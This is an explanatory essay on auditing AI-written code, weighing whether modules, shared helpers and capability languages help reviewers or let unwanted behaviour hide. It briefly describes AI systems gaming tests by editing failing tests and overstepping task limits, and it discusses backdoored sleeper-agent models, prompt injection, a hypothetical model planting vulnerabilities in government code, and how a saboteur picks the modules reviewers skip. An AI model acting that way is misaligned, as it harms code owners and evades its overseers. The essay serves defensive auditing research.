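# Auditing AI-written code: do modules and reuse help reviewers or hide unwanted behaviour?

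## What reviewers look for, and what they see

In code review, someone other than the author checks a proposed change to a program before it takes effect. Software teams have long used it to catch mistakes and to keep code in a state that colleagues can work on. At some companies, AI agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs on their own, now write a large part of the new code. Reviewers of this code still have to find mistakes, but they also have to check whether it does anything its owner would object to, including things somebody put there on purpose. How hard such behaviour is to find depends partly on how the code is laid out.

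### A small program and its parts

Suppose the owner of a web shop sends customer records to an accountant every month. The shop's software has an export feature for this. An employee picks two dates, presses a button and gets a spreadsheet.

Programmers would normally divide such a program into modules, each with its own internal code and an interface through which other parts use it. The shop might have modules for customers, orders, payments and exports. An interface consists of the names, inputs, outputs and documented behaviour that other code can rely on. For the export module, this could be a single function, `export_customers`, which takes a start date and an end date, returns a file, and is documented as leaving out card numbers. A programmer who wants a "monthly report" button can call that function without ever looking at how it works. This is called abstraction, and nobody could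 keep track of a large program without it.

The newsletter and the customer-support page also need to leave out card numbers. The programmer can write one function, say `remove_private_fields`, for all three features to call. This is a shared helper. Or the programmer can write clones, which are separate lines in each feature that do the same job, perhaps in different words. If the shop later starts to store dates of birth and wants to keep those private too, a shared helper needs only one edit to update all three features. With clones, someone has to find three places and may miss one. But a bad line in the helper affects all three features, rather than just the one it would affect in a clone.

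Nobody at the shop wants to write the code that produces a spreadsheet file, so they download a library that does it. The library is a dependency, which means code from elsewhere that the program uses. Dependencies have dependencies of their own, so even a small shop can end up running more code written by strangers than by its own staff.

### From an agent's edit to a release

Suppose the export ignores the end date, and the owner asks an agent to fix it. The agent searches the files, finds the export module, edits a working copy of the program and usually runs some tests before it shows anything to anybody. Then it opens a pull request, which is a proposed change, submitted for review before it joins the program. What the reviewer sees there is mostly the diff, the list of lines added and removed. It might look like this:

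```diff
- rows = list_customers(start)
+ rows = list_customers(start, end)
  return write_sheet(remove_private_fields(rows))
```

The minus sign marks the old line and the plus sign the new one. The last line is unchanged and is there for context. The fragment uses three functions, but the diff doesn't show the code inside any of them. Whoever approves the change is trusting that `list_customers` does something sensible with an end date, that the helper still removes what it is supposed to remove, and that the spreadsheet library only writes spreadsheets. The reviewer can open the files that define these functions and check, but nothing on the screen requires it.

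Alongside the review, automated tests call the code with known inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, so they cover the cases that somebody thought of. An AI reviewer may also read the diff and leave comments. A person then approves the change, asks for revisions or rejects it, though some teams let an AI reviewer decide on minor changes. An approved change joins the main copy of the program, and a build system later packs that copy and its dependencies into a release. People seldom read anything at this last stage, although the release can differ from what reviewers read. Part of the xz backdoor of 2024, for example, was in the release files of a compression tool but not in its public source code. The pull request is therefore usually the only point where a reader other than the author looks at the code.

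*Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026) describes how Google's model worked unattended for 11 hours on the company's Agent Development Kit, an open-source framework for building agents. The codebase has roughly 205,000 lines of code in nearly 800 files and nearly 17,000 unit tests (tests of single small parts). The model's task was to find slow spots whose cause lay in a different file from the symptom. Human reviewers let two of the resulting optimisations ship and rejected four. The two that shipped cut preparation time in long sessions by about 40 per cent and made the package load 21 per cent faster from a cold start.

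Reviewers can discuss six changes one at a time, but their ordinary load is heavier because agents raise the number of pull requests. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compares firms that adopted AI tools at different times, with late adopters as a comparison group for early ones, based on records of 300 million work events at 718 firms. Coding productivity rose with both assistants and agents, but output rose by less. With agents, the obstacle was review, which took longer, drew more comments, and sent a larger share of changes back for revision. This is at least consistent with reviewers doing their job, but it also means that careful reading now limits output, which gives a firm in a hurry a reason to do less of it.

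All this concerns review, which checks one proposed change before it becomes part of the program. An audit checks a whole body of code, or a chosen part of it, for unwanted behaviour, no matter when the code was added or who wrote it. An auditor of the shop would read `remove_private_fields` even if nobody had touched it for two years, and would check how parts added months apart interact, which no single diff shows. This takes a long time. If a careful reader gets through 400 lines an hour (an assumed figure, for illustration), Google's 205,000 lines would take more than 500 hours, or about thirteen working weeks. Auditors therefore choose what to read, partly by how the code is divided into modules.

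### Accident and intent

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, whether it got there by accident or on purpose. Suppose the shop's export feature never checks whether the person pressing the button is a member of staff. This is an accidental vulnerability if the author forgot the check, but a backdoor if the author left it out in order to fetch customer records later. A backdoor is code put in on purpose to give someone access or power that the owner did not grant. Sabotage is a broader term for code written on purpose to make a program fail at, or work against, its stated aim. It need not let anyone in. For example, an export could leave out some customers so that the accounts never balance.

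The forgotten check and the omitted check can be the same text, character for character. Why should a reviewer care which it is?

The main reason is that a deliberate flaw sits where its author expects nobody to look, while accidental flaws fall at random with respect to the reviewer's habits. Suppose the shop has ten modules of equal size. A reviewer reads nine carefully, finding 80 per cent of the flaws there, and skips the tenth because it is dull and has never caused trouble. An accidental flaw is equally likely to be in any of the ten, so the chance of catching it is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 per cent. An author who knows the reviewer's habits puts a deliberate flaw in the tenth module, where the reviewer has no chance of catching it.

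Let *a*ᵢ be the chance that the reviewer catches a flaw in module *i*, and *p*ᵢ the chance that an accidental flaw falls there. The catch rate for accidental flaws is then the sum of *p*ᵢ*a*ᵢ over all modules. For sabotage, it is the smallest *a*ᵢ if the saboteur knows every *a*ᵢ and can put the flaw in any module. A partial remedy is for the reviewer to choose at random which module to skip, after the code is submitted. Knowing the reviewer's habits then doesn't help the saboteur, and the chance of catching the flaw goes back to 72 per cent.

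Real cases are less stark than this. Accidental bugs cluster in difficult code, which reviewers tend to read closely. A saboteur has to put the flaw where it will have an effect, which rules out many places that reviewers rarely check. Saboteurs can also misjudge the reviewer. Still, a good record at finding ordinary bugs is weak evidence that a reviewer will find deliberate ones.

Intent is also hard to establish after the fact. *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) reports that code from Qwen3-Coder, a coding model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, was 19 per cent more likely to be hackable when the task was an application for a US defence contractor. The model also systematically wrote more vulnerable code for a US organisation than for a Chinese one. Someone could have trained the model to do this, but the difference could equally be a by-product of the text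 it learned from, and the percentage alone is not enough to tell which. The contractor needs to fix the flaw either way, but a planted flaw also calls for a search through everything else by the same author.

### How an AI author comes to write unwanted code

Unwanted behaviour can get into AI-written code in four main ways. The model can make an ordinary error. It can follow instructions that an outsider planted in text it reads, such as a web page or a tool's output. Someone may have tampered with the model so that it writes harmful code under certain conditions. Or training may have given the model aims of its own that it pursues through the code.

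Errors are the longest-studied source of unwanted behaviour in AI-written code. Ji, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code*, gave five models the same prompts, chosen to cover situations where insecure code was likely. Almost half of the resulting snippets had bugs, many of them serious. They also cite an earlier study by Fu and colleagues (2024) of 452 snippets that the assistant GitHub Copilot had produced in public projects, which found known types of weakness in 32.8 per cent of the Python snippets and 24.5 per cent of the JavaScript ones. These models are several generations old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. Ji and colleagues also treat attacks on the model as a separate risk from its errors, a distinction that remains more useful than the rates.

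Outsiders can slip instructions to an agent because it reads a lot that its owner did not write, and it may not reliably distinguish material to work on from instructions to follow. These slipped-in instructions can also affect later models, because developers train new agents on records of what older agents did. If an outsider misleads an agent while someone is collecting those records, the next model can learn the bad behaviour.

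Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how an attacker could tamper with a capable agent by editing fewer than ten of its neurons, the small units that make up the network. The result would be a sleeper agent, a model that behaves normally until some condition triggers harmful behaviour. The same research found that frontier agents can spot such edits as anomalies in the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine how it behaves. This is encouraging for anyone who holds the weights, but a company that rents a model over the internet can inspect only the code the model produces. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related danger for coding agents, in which poisoned training data or a poisoned saved copy of a model leads to malicious actions, including running an attacker's commands on the user's machine.

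The policy researcher Banerjee describes a hypothetical model that writes good code except when it detects from context that it is in a US government codebase, where it introduces subtle vulnerabilities. Testing the model on ordinary tasks would probably not reveal this, and the people reviewing the government's code would be the ones with a chance to notice.

The most disputed source of unwanted behaviour is a model having aims of its own, though developers do test for milder, related problems. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes an assessment of "specification gaming, cheating and overreach". Specification gaming means following the literal wording of a task while missing its purpose, as when an agent edits a failing test instead of fixing the faulty code.

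These routes differ in how well the flaw's author knows the reviewer. An outsider who leaves instructions on a web page may never have seen the shop's code. An agent with its own aims can read the code, the tests and quite possibly the team's written guidance for reviewers, so it is most like the saboteur in the calculation above.

### How much of the code, and how much steering

Google says AI generated 25 per cent of its new code in October 2024, 50 per cent by autumn 2025 and 75 per cent in 2026, with human developers reviewing the result, as The Decoder reports in *Google says 75 percent of its new code*. Anthropic's Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025, according to a summary by the agency Winsome Marketing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* adds that the company's engineers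 ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025.

These figures come from leading AI developers measuring themselves. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) points out that nobody has measured the share across the industry. The closest evidence it cites is a survey of 1,149 technology professionals by Sonar, which sells code-checking tools. Respondents estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42 per cent of the code they contributed in 2025.

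People can stay involved in development even when AI writes a large share of the code. In October 2026 Google reported no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research and development, and said that humans remained involved even where parts of the work were becoming automatic. But people who are involved may not read the code closely. Someone can tell an agent what to build, correct it along the way, and still only skim the diff.

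### The question

Reviewers have limited time to check this code, and may be working against an author who knows where they will look. People disagree about whether modules and shared code help the reviewer or the author. Those who favour structure say that clear modules and single shared helpers leave less to read and make anything out of place easier to see. Those who distrust abstraction reply that whenever a reviewer trusts a function's name without reading its code, the function could do something other than what its name suggests. Others think that reading is the wrong check however the code is arranged, and that auditors should test what a program does and limit what it can do.

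## The view that modular code is easier to audit

Programmers have argued for modules since the early 1970s, mostly because modules make a program easier to change. The same idea extends to auditing. If everything relevant to a question is in one module, an auditor can read that module and skip the rest. How much an auditor can safely skip depends on whether anything stops the unread code from interfering, and supporters of modular code disagree a good deal on that point.

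### Two papers from the 1970s

The computer scientist David Parnas gave the idea its usual name, information hiding. His example, in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), was a small program that takes a list of titles, rotates the words of each one and prints every rotation in alphabetical order, so that people can look up a title under any of its words. The obvious way to divide the program is to have one module read the titles, one rotate them, one sort and one print. All four then work directly on the same tables in memory, so changing how titles are stored means changing every module. Parnas instead gave each module a design decision to hide. A single module stored the titles, and the others could reach them only through its interface.

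This helps readers as well as programmers. In the first version, the printing module makes sense only to someone who understands the other three, because they determine the format of the tables it prints from. In the second, a reader can study it on its own. Parnas gave this as his subjective judgement and did not test it on readers.

Three years later Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, applied similar reasoning to the parts of a system that control who may do what. Their principle of economy of mechanism is to "keep the design as simple and small as possible", and they had a reason specific to protection. People usually notice an ordinary mistake because it gives them a wrong answer, but they may never notice one that lets the wrong person see a record, because in normal work they don't try to open records they have no right to. Somebody therefore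 has to inspect the protection code line by line, which is practical only if there isn't much of it.

### Twelve copies or one helper

Suppose twelve features of the web shop handle customer records, and each has to confirm that the person using it is a member of staff. The 30-line check finds the person's login, tests whether it has expired, looks up the account and its role, and logs any refusal. If the programmers copy the check into all twelve features, a careful auditor has 12 × 30 = 360 lines to read. If they put it in a shared helper and call it with one line from each feature, the auditor has 30 + 12 = 42. At the assumed rate of 400 lines an hour, that takes a little over six minutes instead of 54. For a check of *k* lines used in *n* places, the auditor reads *nk* lines if the code is copied and *k* + *n* if it is shared, so the saving grows with both numbers and disappears when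 the check is a single line.

The clones are also more tiring to read than the helper. The auditor has to read every copy because they may not be identical, and after eight correct copies it is easy to miss a reversed condition in the ninth, which a saboteur could exploit. Fixing the helper takes one edit, but if a programmer has a 95 per cent chance of finding and correctly fixing each of the twelve clones, independently of the others, the chance of fixing them all is 0.95¹², or about 54 per cent.

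The auditor also has to look beyond those 42 lines. They show whether the check is sound and whether twelve features use it properly, but a thirteenth feature might have no check at all. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every protected object. The helper makes this easier to confirm, because the auditor can search for its name and compare the results with a list of the features that handle customer records, though somebody still has to draw up that list.

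The same paper advises designers to keep shared mechanisms to a minimum, since a faulty one harms everyone who relies on it. A helper that guards twelve features therefore deserves a slower reading than any single clone. An auditor could read the helper eleven times and the twelve calls once and still get through fewer lines than with the clones, but this advantage depends on somebody reading the helper at all.

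### Concepts and synchronizations

A shared helper simplifies one check, but Meng and Jackson (2025), in *What You See Is What It Does*, propose organising a whole application so that its code matches what its users see it do. Jackson, quoted in MIT EECS's *MIT researchers propose a new model for legible, modular software*, complains that in ordinary software, anyone who wants to understand a feature such as sharing has to "hunt for it in three or four different places", and then finds the connections buried in low-level code.

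Their design has two kinds of part. The first is the concept, a service with one purpose that users would recognise, such as passwords, comments or upvotes. Each concept has its own stored data and actions. The password concept, for example, can set and check a user's password. It represents each user only by an identifier, and names and email addresses belong to other concepts. A concept may not call another concept's actions or read its data.

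Since concepts can't call each other, something else has to connect them. This is the job of synchronizations, short rules with up to three clauses. The *when* clause lists actions that have happened, the optional *where* clause sets conditions on the stored data, and the *then* clause lists the actions to run next. The web shop's export feature might need a rule like this one, written here in ordinary English rather than in Meng and Jackson's notation:

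```
when   someone requests a customer export
where  that person is a member of staff
then   run the export
```

An engine applies the rules as the program runs. It treats an incoming web request as an action too, so everything that follows can be traced to a request and a chain of rules. The engine records each action with the rule that triggered it, and all actions that stem from one request carry the same label.

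This design appeals to auditors because it keeps the connections in one place. To find out who can run an export, an auditor lists the rules with an export in their *then* clause. A rule without the staff condition would be on that list, missing the middle of its three lines. In ordinary code, the same omission could be anywhere between the web page and the database.

Meng and Jackson tried the design on RealWorld, a benchmark for which programmers have built more than 100 versions of the same blogging site with different tools. They first wrote the server side by hand and confirmed that it passed the benchmark's automated tests, then had a language model write a second version. For each concept, the model wrote a specification from a brief prompt and then code from the specification, without seeing the other concepts. Nearly all of these steps worked the first time, but the synchronizations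 took several rounds.

One of the faults in those rounds is the kind an auditor looks for. The generated rules didn't ensure that a person deleting a comment was its author. The layout would have made the missing rule easy to see for a reader who thought to look for it, but Meng and Jackson found the gap only through some ad hoc tests of their own. The benchmark's standard tests don't cover this requirement.

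The engine's records also helped diagnose another bug. When someone tried to register with an unacceptable password, the program created the account before rejecting the password, so a second attempt failed because the name was taken. Meng and Jackson looked up the actions the failed request had triggered, found the rules responsible for them and gave those rules to a language model, which identified the cause. The fix added two rules and changed one.

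They also report that having so many small rules makes it harder to take in a whole series of actions at a glance. In their example, registering one user involves six rules, or eight after the repair, and a reader has to put the sequence together. The case study shows that a model can write a small application in this form. The layout makes it plausible that the form also helps an auditor, but they had not yet compared their version systematically with the others, and nobody was asked to find planted flaws in any of them.

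Jackson's January 2026 talk, *modular & legible software for AI (& human) coders*, described a class of 75 students who used the method, with Google's Gemini writing the server code. One aim he listed was to "seal audited components". A password concept is much the same in every application, so reviewers could check it once, and developers could then reuse it unchanged and write only the synchronizations. This would extend the idea of the shared helper to a whole industry. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) similarly proposes that AI-written code connect certified modules, with a compiler checking that the connections fit the modules' interfaces.

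### Boundaries that exist only in name

This view assumes that modules stay within their boundaries. *The Modular Imperative* (Kravchuk-Kirilyuk, Graciolli and Amin, 2025) argues that modularity should be a guiding principle for AI-written code, but warns that splitting code over several files is not enough. The parts also need coherent boundaries, few dependencies on each other, and abstractions that other code can reuse.

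Their small experiments with Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, show the difference. When asked for a mock dashboard for a blog, the model wrote a single 586-line file. When they specified the modules they wanted, it produced separate files with consistent interfaces. But the code grew to about 2,300 lines without doing anything more, the components depended on each other in ways their interfaces didn't show, and some data was duplicated and would have to be kept in sync by hand. An auditor would have had four times as much code to read, and the separate files would have helped less than their names suggested.

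In another test they asked for a new module that would count the items in a to-do list. The list's module had a public interface that supplied what was needed, but in one of two runs the new module bypassed it and read two private variables, `_todos` and `_nextId`, directly. JavaScript programmers use a leading underscore to mark a variable as private, but the language doesn't enforce this convention, so the program still ran. Two runs are too few to tell how often models do this, but one shows that the convention alone doesn't prevent it.

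People also break such boundaries. Many versions of the RealWorld blogging site have three layers, for web requests, the application's own rules and storage, and only the storage layer is supposed to access the database. Meng and Jackson looked at a few of these versions and found code in the middle layer that accessed the database directly, and article code that accessed the internals of the user module. This code need not be malicious, but an auditor who read only the storage layer to learn everything the program does to its data would have missed some of it.

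A module boundary is only named if it exists in file names, comments, conventions or a team's rules, and code that crosses it still runs. It is enforced if a tool rejects code that crosses it or the running system blocks the crossing. Named boundaries help prevent mistakes because most programmers follow them most of the time, but a saboteur has no reason to follow them.

Some designs offer partial protection. Meng and Jackson's generated concepts stayed separate because the model wrote each one without seeing the others. This guards against accidental dependencies, but it depends on how they produced the code, and an author with access to the whole program wouldn't be bound by it. Concepts may also use lower-level services such as databases and networks, and the paper describes nothing that would stop a password concept from sending passwords elsewhere. Compilers that check types ensure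 that values passed between modules are of the declared type. For the web shop's `remove_private_fields`, a compiler could guarantee that the function takes a table of customers and returns one, but not that the card numbers have been removed.

### Boundaries that the language enforces

Van Cutsem's lecture *designing least authority javascript apps* quotes Mark Miller, a designer of secure programming languages, as saying that "Security is just an extreme form of Modularity". Van Cutsem explains that both disciplines remove needless dependencies between parts of a program, modularity to guard against unintended bugs and security to guard against deliberate exploits.

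One way to get the extreme form is to build it into the programming language. In most languages, any code in a program can do whatever the program as a whole can do. If the web shop's software can open files and send data over the internet, so can the library that makes its spreadsheets. In an object-capability language, a piece of code starts with no access to anything outside itself and can use only what other code passes to it. Saltzer and Schroeder defined a capability as "an unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder's right to use some object. Here, the ticket is an ordinary reference to the object, of the kind programmers already pass between functions.

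Mettler, Wagner and Close built such a language in *Joe-E* (2010) by removing features from Java. One of their aims was "design for review", which means writing software so that reviewers can verify its security goals as easily as possible. Their first example is a log that other code can add entries to. It is a class of about ten lines, with the text in a private variable and one public method, which appends to it. A reviewer wants to know whether any other code could change or delete old entries.

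The reviewer can answer this from those ten lines in Joe-E but not in Java, even though the variable is marked private. Java's reflection feature lets a running program examine its own parts, and it can bypass the private marking. Java programs can also call native methods, which are functions written in another language and not bound by Java's rules. Code elsewhere may be unlikely to use either of these to tamper with the log, but the reviewer would have to read the entire application to be sure.

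Joe-E closes these routes with a verifier, a program that checks the source code one file at a time and rejects anything outside the permitted subset. It bans native methods and blocks the dangerous parts of reflection. Global variables, which any code can read, may hold only data that never changes, so code can't use them to share capabilities. The verifier also blocks the parts of Java's standard library that let code reach the outside world without being given a capability. For example, Joe-E code can open a file only if other code has passed it a file object, whereas ordinary Java code needs only the file's path.

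With these rules in place, a function's list of inputs also limits what it can do. Mettler and colleagues give the example of a downloaded plugin that turns image files into pictures. It receives an array of bytes and returns another, and its interface requires it to keep no memory between calls. The worst a malicious plugin can do to the data is return the wrong picture. It can't send the image to anyone, save it to disk, or leak details of one image into the next. A reviewer can establish this without reading any of the plugin's code.

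The same treatment would suit the web shop's spreadsheet library, which needs only rows of data and somewhere to put the result. It would not prevent an export that leaves out some customers. Capabilities limit what code can access, so any code that handles the customer list could still commit this kind of sabotage.

For harms that do require access, enforcing module boundaries leaves fewer hiding places for a saboteur, even one who knows which of the shop's ten modules the reviewer skips. Suppose only three of the modules ever hold, or can obtain, a capability to customer records. A saboteur who wants to leak those records has to use one of those three, so a reviewer checking for leaks can skip the other seven and read the three carefully. If the boundaries are named but not enforced, the saboteur can use any of the ten.

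### A review that allowed for malicious programmers

Krishnamurthy, Mettler and Wagner (2010), in *Fine-Grained Privilege Separation for Web Applications*, applied this in a security review. They wrote a simple webmail service, mostly in Joe-E, with eight components for tasks such as logging in and reading, writing and deleting mail. They then tried to show that an attacker without a user's password could neither alter that user's mailbox nor learn the contents of its messages. They assumed the attacker might be working with the programmers who wrote the components.

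Krishnamurthy and colleagues wrote out an argument for each security property and checked the code that the argument depended on, whereas many security reviews search for bugs, starting in the most likely places. To find what code could alter a user's mail directly, they looked for every component that could obtain a capability to modify the mailbox files. They found two, the code that sets up each session and the component that deletes messages. For privacy, the configuration file showed that only two of the eight components received the capability to read a logged-in user's mail, one to list the inbox and one to display a message. They also read the code for logins, new accounts and outgoing mail, through which one user's session might affect another's, but they did not need to review the rest of the application.

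This is the closest of these works to an audit for deliberate harm, but the reviewers had designed the framework and written the application themselves. Nobody planted flaws for them to find or compared their review time with that for the same service in plain Java. The argument also excluded covert channels, which are indirect signals such as the timing of an action. Krishnamurthy and colleagues say it is unknown whether the method makes such verification practical for large, complex applications. Throughput when listing 1,000 messages was also about 20 per cent lower than with the standard framework.

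Joe-E's guarantees also depend on code that reviewers must trust and therefore read. Any part of a program written in unrestricted Java can break the rules, so it still needs a full review. The Waterken web server, the main system that Mettler and colleagues describe, has about 13,000 lines of Joe-E and 4,000 of Java, so nearly a quarter of it needs that review. They also had to check Java's standard library by hand to decide which functions were safe to allow. They blocked the harmless-looking `getParentFile`, which returns the folder that contains a given file, because code with access to one file could call it repeatedly to reach the top-level folder and, from there, everything else on the disk. Reviewers of an earlier object-capability language, E, had found several functions that its designers had allowed by mistake, and Mettler and colleagues call this manual review a substantial weakness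 of their approach. They add that most programmers would need training and that existing Java code will mostly not pass the verifier.

Interest in the approach has revived now that agents write code. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) applies it to agents that write in a restricted form of the Scala language, in which the compiler tracks the capabilities that each piece of code holds. *Securing AI Agents With Tracked Capabilities in TACIT* (2026), which describes a related system, reports that agents could write such code with no significant loss in task performance. This suggests that training those who write the code may be less of an obstacle than it was in 2010. These languages set limits between parts of a program, whereas a sandbox confines a running program from outside. *Vx* (2026), a new language in the same family, still lets some trusted code call the operating system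 directly, but it has an audit option that lists this code, so an auditor knows where to start reading.

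## The view that abstraction hides behaviour from reviewers

Most programmers don't use languages like Joe-E, so little besides convention stops an unread module from doing more than its stated job. People who distrust abstraction point out that it lets reviewers skip lines, and the author could have put unwanted behaviour in any of them. They have four main arguments, and a further worry about code written by AI.

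### A name is the author's claim

A function's name states what its author claims the code does, and most programming languages don't check that claim. A reviewer who reads only the name learns only what the author wants readers to believe about the code.

Avidan and Feitelson, in *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, measured how much readers depend on names by asking nine professional developers to work out what six short functions from popular Java libraries did. Each function's own name was removed. Some developers saw the original variable names from the start, while others began with single letters and got the real names in stages. The names helped a great deal for three of the functions. Developers with the names understood one of these, which reverses part of a list, in 2.5 to 8 minutes, while those who began with single letters took 7 to 19.

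In two other functions the names did harm. One replaces individual characters in a text, but its variable names led readers to think that it replaces one phrase with another. Two of the four developers who saw the names from the start made this mistake, while everyone who began with single letters got it right. Avidan and Feitelson were not looking for bad names and were surprised to find them in half of their functions. A sixth function called a system function that copies data. Everyone who began with single letters read the system function's documentation, and nobody in the other group felt the need to. The groups were tiny, but names that made sense stopped people from looking further, which is what the critics worry about.

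Language models also rely on names. Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, had four models summarise code with and without meaningful names. GPT-4o recognised one program as the game Minesweeper, but without the names it could only describe the code line by line. Across a set of such programs, its score fell from 87 to 59 out of 100. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, replaced the names with ones from unrelated code, and the models' answers often shifted towards what the new names suggested. Different prompts and extra training did not fix this. The models in both studies are old, GPT-3.5 among them, so the effect may be much larger or smaller in current models.

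Abstraction is less clearly to blame. The developers who misread the character-replacing function could see all of its code. Copying a helper's code into every feature that needs it would therefore still leave many names that could mislead reviewers.

Software can also compare a name with the code it stands for. *Deep Learning-Based Identification of Inconsistent Method Names* (2025), one of several works on such checks, describes two main approaches. One searches a large collection of code for comparable examples, and the other generates a name for the function and uses it to judge the existing one. Either might well flag a `remove_private_fields` function that removes nothing. They are less promising when a function does what its name describes and something else as well, because the name is accurate but incomplete, so a person has to read the function to find the extra behaviour.

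### One edit to a helper changes every caller

Suppose the reviewer of the web shop's export feature is diligent, opens `remove_private_fields` and finds that it works. This tells them about the helper as it is that day. Some months later, support staff want to see customers' dates of birth so that they can confirm who is on the phone, and an agent submits this change to the helper:

```diff
- PRIVATE_FIELDS = ["card_number", "date_of_birth"]
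+ PRIVATE_FIELDS = ["card_number"]
```

The support page now does what the staff asked for, but the accountant's monthly spreadsheet and the newsletter feature now also receive every customer's date of birth. Neither feature appears in the diff, because nobody edited them. If each feature had its own copy of the helper, the agent could have changed only the support page's copy. Here the critics are right that sharing code lets a change reach places that the reviewer of that change doesn't see.

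*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) also says that reviewers may easily spot an obvious error in the changed lines but find it much harder to predict side effects on distant modules.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a test of whether coding agents stay within the limits of their task, found unintended changes to the insides of functions in up to 59 per cent of cases. Changes to a function's signature, meaning its name, inputs and outputs, stayed below 5 per cent almost everywhere. A stable signature is usually good because the code that calls the function keeps running, but someone reading that code has no sign that the function has changed. The agents sometimes wrote functions without looking at the other files those functions depended on, so an agent making the edit above might not know that the newsletter existed.

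One reply to this view is that software can list the places that call a helper. *CG-Diff* (2026) describes a tool that organises a change by which functions call which, and reports how reviewers did with it and with GitHub's usual view. On GitHub, one participant relied on the browser's search box, and another gave up on finding a function after a long search. With the tool, they could click from a function to its definition or to all the places that call it. In the shop example, such a list would show the reviewer that the export and the newsletter both call the helper, before any dates of birth were sent out.

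Clones are harder to find than the callers of a shared function, since they may have no name in common to search for. But even with a list of callers, the reviewer still has to work out what a change to the function means for each one, which is feasible for three callers but impractical for three hundred. The list can also be incomplete, because in languages such as Python a program may choose which function to call while it is running.

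### Delocalised plans

A reviewer could read every function in a program, find each one sound, and still miss what they do together. Suppose the shop's export module saves its spreadsheets, including the customer list, in a folder from which staff can download them. Another module, written a year earlier, publishes everything in that folder on the website, because the folder then held only product photographs. Together the two modules put the customer list on the internet, although each looks harmless on its own and neither one's code refers to the other.

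Letovsky and Soloway (1986) named this difficulty in *Delocalized Plans and Program Comprehension*. They call a programmer's technique for reaching a goal a plan, and a plan is delocalised when the lines that carry it out are scattered over distant parts of the program. Readers then see one piece at a time and have to guess at the rest.

They filmed six professional programmers thinking aloud as they added a feature to a small personnel database. The program could already delete a record, and the new feature was to restore one. One programmer found a line in the delete routine that added one to a count of changes. The documentation explained what the variable counted but not how the program used the count. "Is restoring a record a change? I guess so," he said, and copied the line. The main routine used the count at the end of a session to decide whether to save the database. Restoring a record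 undoes a deletion, so the count should have gone down. His version would save the database more often than necessary.

Another line in the same routine set a pointer to zero. One programmer, confused by this, traced the value through the program until he found out why. A more experienced colleague immediately gave a plausible but wrong explanation based on the documentation.

Both errors wasted only a little computing time, and six people is a small sample. But the program was only about 300 lines long, and some participants remarked that its documentation was better than average. Letovsky and Soloway suggest that programmers are most likely to leave an assumption unchecked when it is plausible, seems unimportant and would take effort to verify. These conditions would also help a saboteur hide unwanted behaviour.

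Modular code may have more of these scattered plans. Object-oriented programming, a common way of building modules, divides a program into objects that each hold some data and the functions that work on it. In *Object-oriented inspection in the face of delocalisation*, Dunsmore, Roper and Wood (2000) analysed the flaws that readers of such code had found hardest to spot. Many were delocalised, meaning the information needed to recognise them was spread through the software. The researchers argue that key features of object-oriented languages are likely to make delocalisation worse.

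Part of the problem is that reviewers have to hold the pieces in mind. *Breaking the Alphabet* (2026), a paper on the order in which review tools present files, lists delocalised bugs and changes to many files among the demands that often exceed a reviewer's working memory. In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli had 50 people, most of them professional developers, review code with planted flaws. Those with better working memory tended to find more of the delocalised flaws (a rank correlation of 0.24, where 1 would be a perfect match), but for other flaws the correlation was practically zero. Time spent on the review predicted how many delocalised flaws people found better than working memory did.

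The same experiment also gives a reason to use abstraction. Reviewers found 59 per cent of the flaws in a small change but only 35 per cent in larger ones. Because the flaws differed, Baum and colleagues also compared one type that appeared in both, a function call with two inputs swapped. In the small change, 38 of 50 reviewers caught it. In one larger change, only 9 of 25 reviewers caught such a flaw, counting only those who reviewed that change before the other large one. Reviewers of larger changes may have been mentally overloaded or may have put less effort into each line. Either way, a program with no abstraction would give reviewers far more code to read, as with the twelve copies of the staff check, and might be too long for anyone to read. Writing everything out in full would also not bring the export and the photograph publisher any closer together.

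Letovsky and Soloway also accepted the distance, but proposed that documentation should record each variable's purpose as well as its contents, and that tools should trace where a value goes. They added that looking something up must be easy enough that readers do it routinely. Meng and Jackson's synchronizations are a more radical answer because they gather the connections between modules into rules that an auditor can list. In the shop, though, the two modules are connected only through a folder, which a list of rules might not reveal.

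### The layer where reading stops

An auditor who had read all of the shop's code and libraries would still be relying on things they had not read. Other programs have to translate or interpret source code before a computer can run it, and those programs run on an operating system and a processor.

In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson (1984), co-creator of the Unix operating system, described tampering with a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for the machine. Whenever the compiler translated Unix's login program, it added a backdoor that let Thompson log in as any user. He then explained how to remove every trace of the tampering from the source code of both programs while keeping the backdoor, so that someone could read all of that code and find nothing wrong.

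Thompson concluded that no amount of scrutiny of source code makes it safe to use code from people you don't trust. His example was a compiler, but he could have used other programs that handle programs, or even the instructions built into a processor. The lower the layer, the harder such tampering is to detect. The lecture's subtitle suggests that it may matter more to trust the people who wrote the software, but that advice is hard to apply when the author is a language model.

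However, this argument applies to any program that somebody checks by reading, whether it has one shared helper or twelve clones, so it is not an objection to modules in particular. Programmers have also since devised a way to check a compiler for this kind of tampering. And a saboteur can exploit an unread layer only if they can change it. An agent that submits pull requests to the web shop can edit `remove_private_fields`, but it normally has no way to alter the compiler.

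Asking who can change the code below a given point is a better way for auditors to decide where to stop than habit or boredom. The compiler may be a fairly safe place to stop, but the spreadsheet library is less safe, because strangers maintain it and an agent can replace it with another version by editing a single line.
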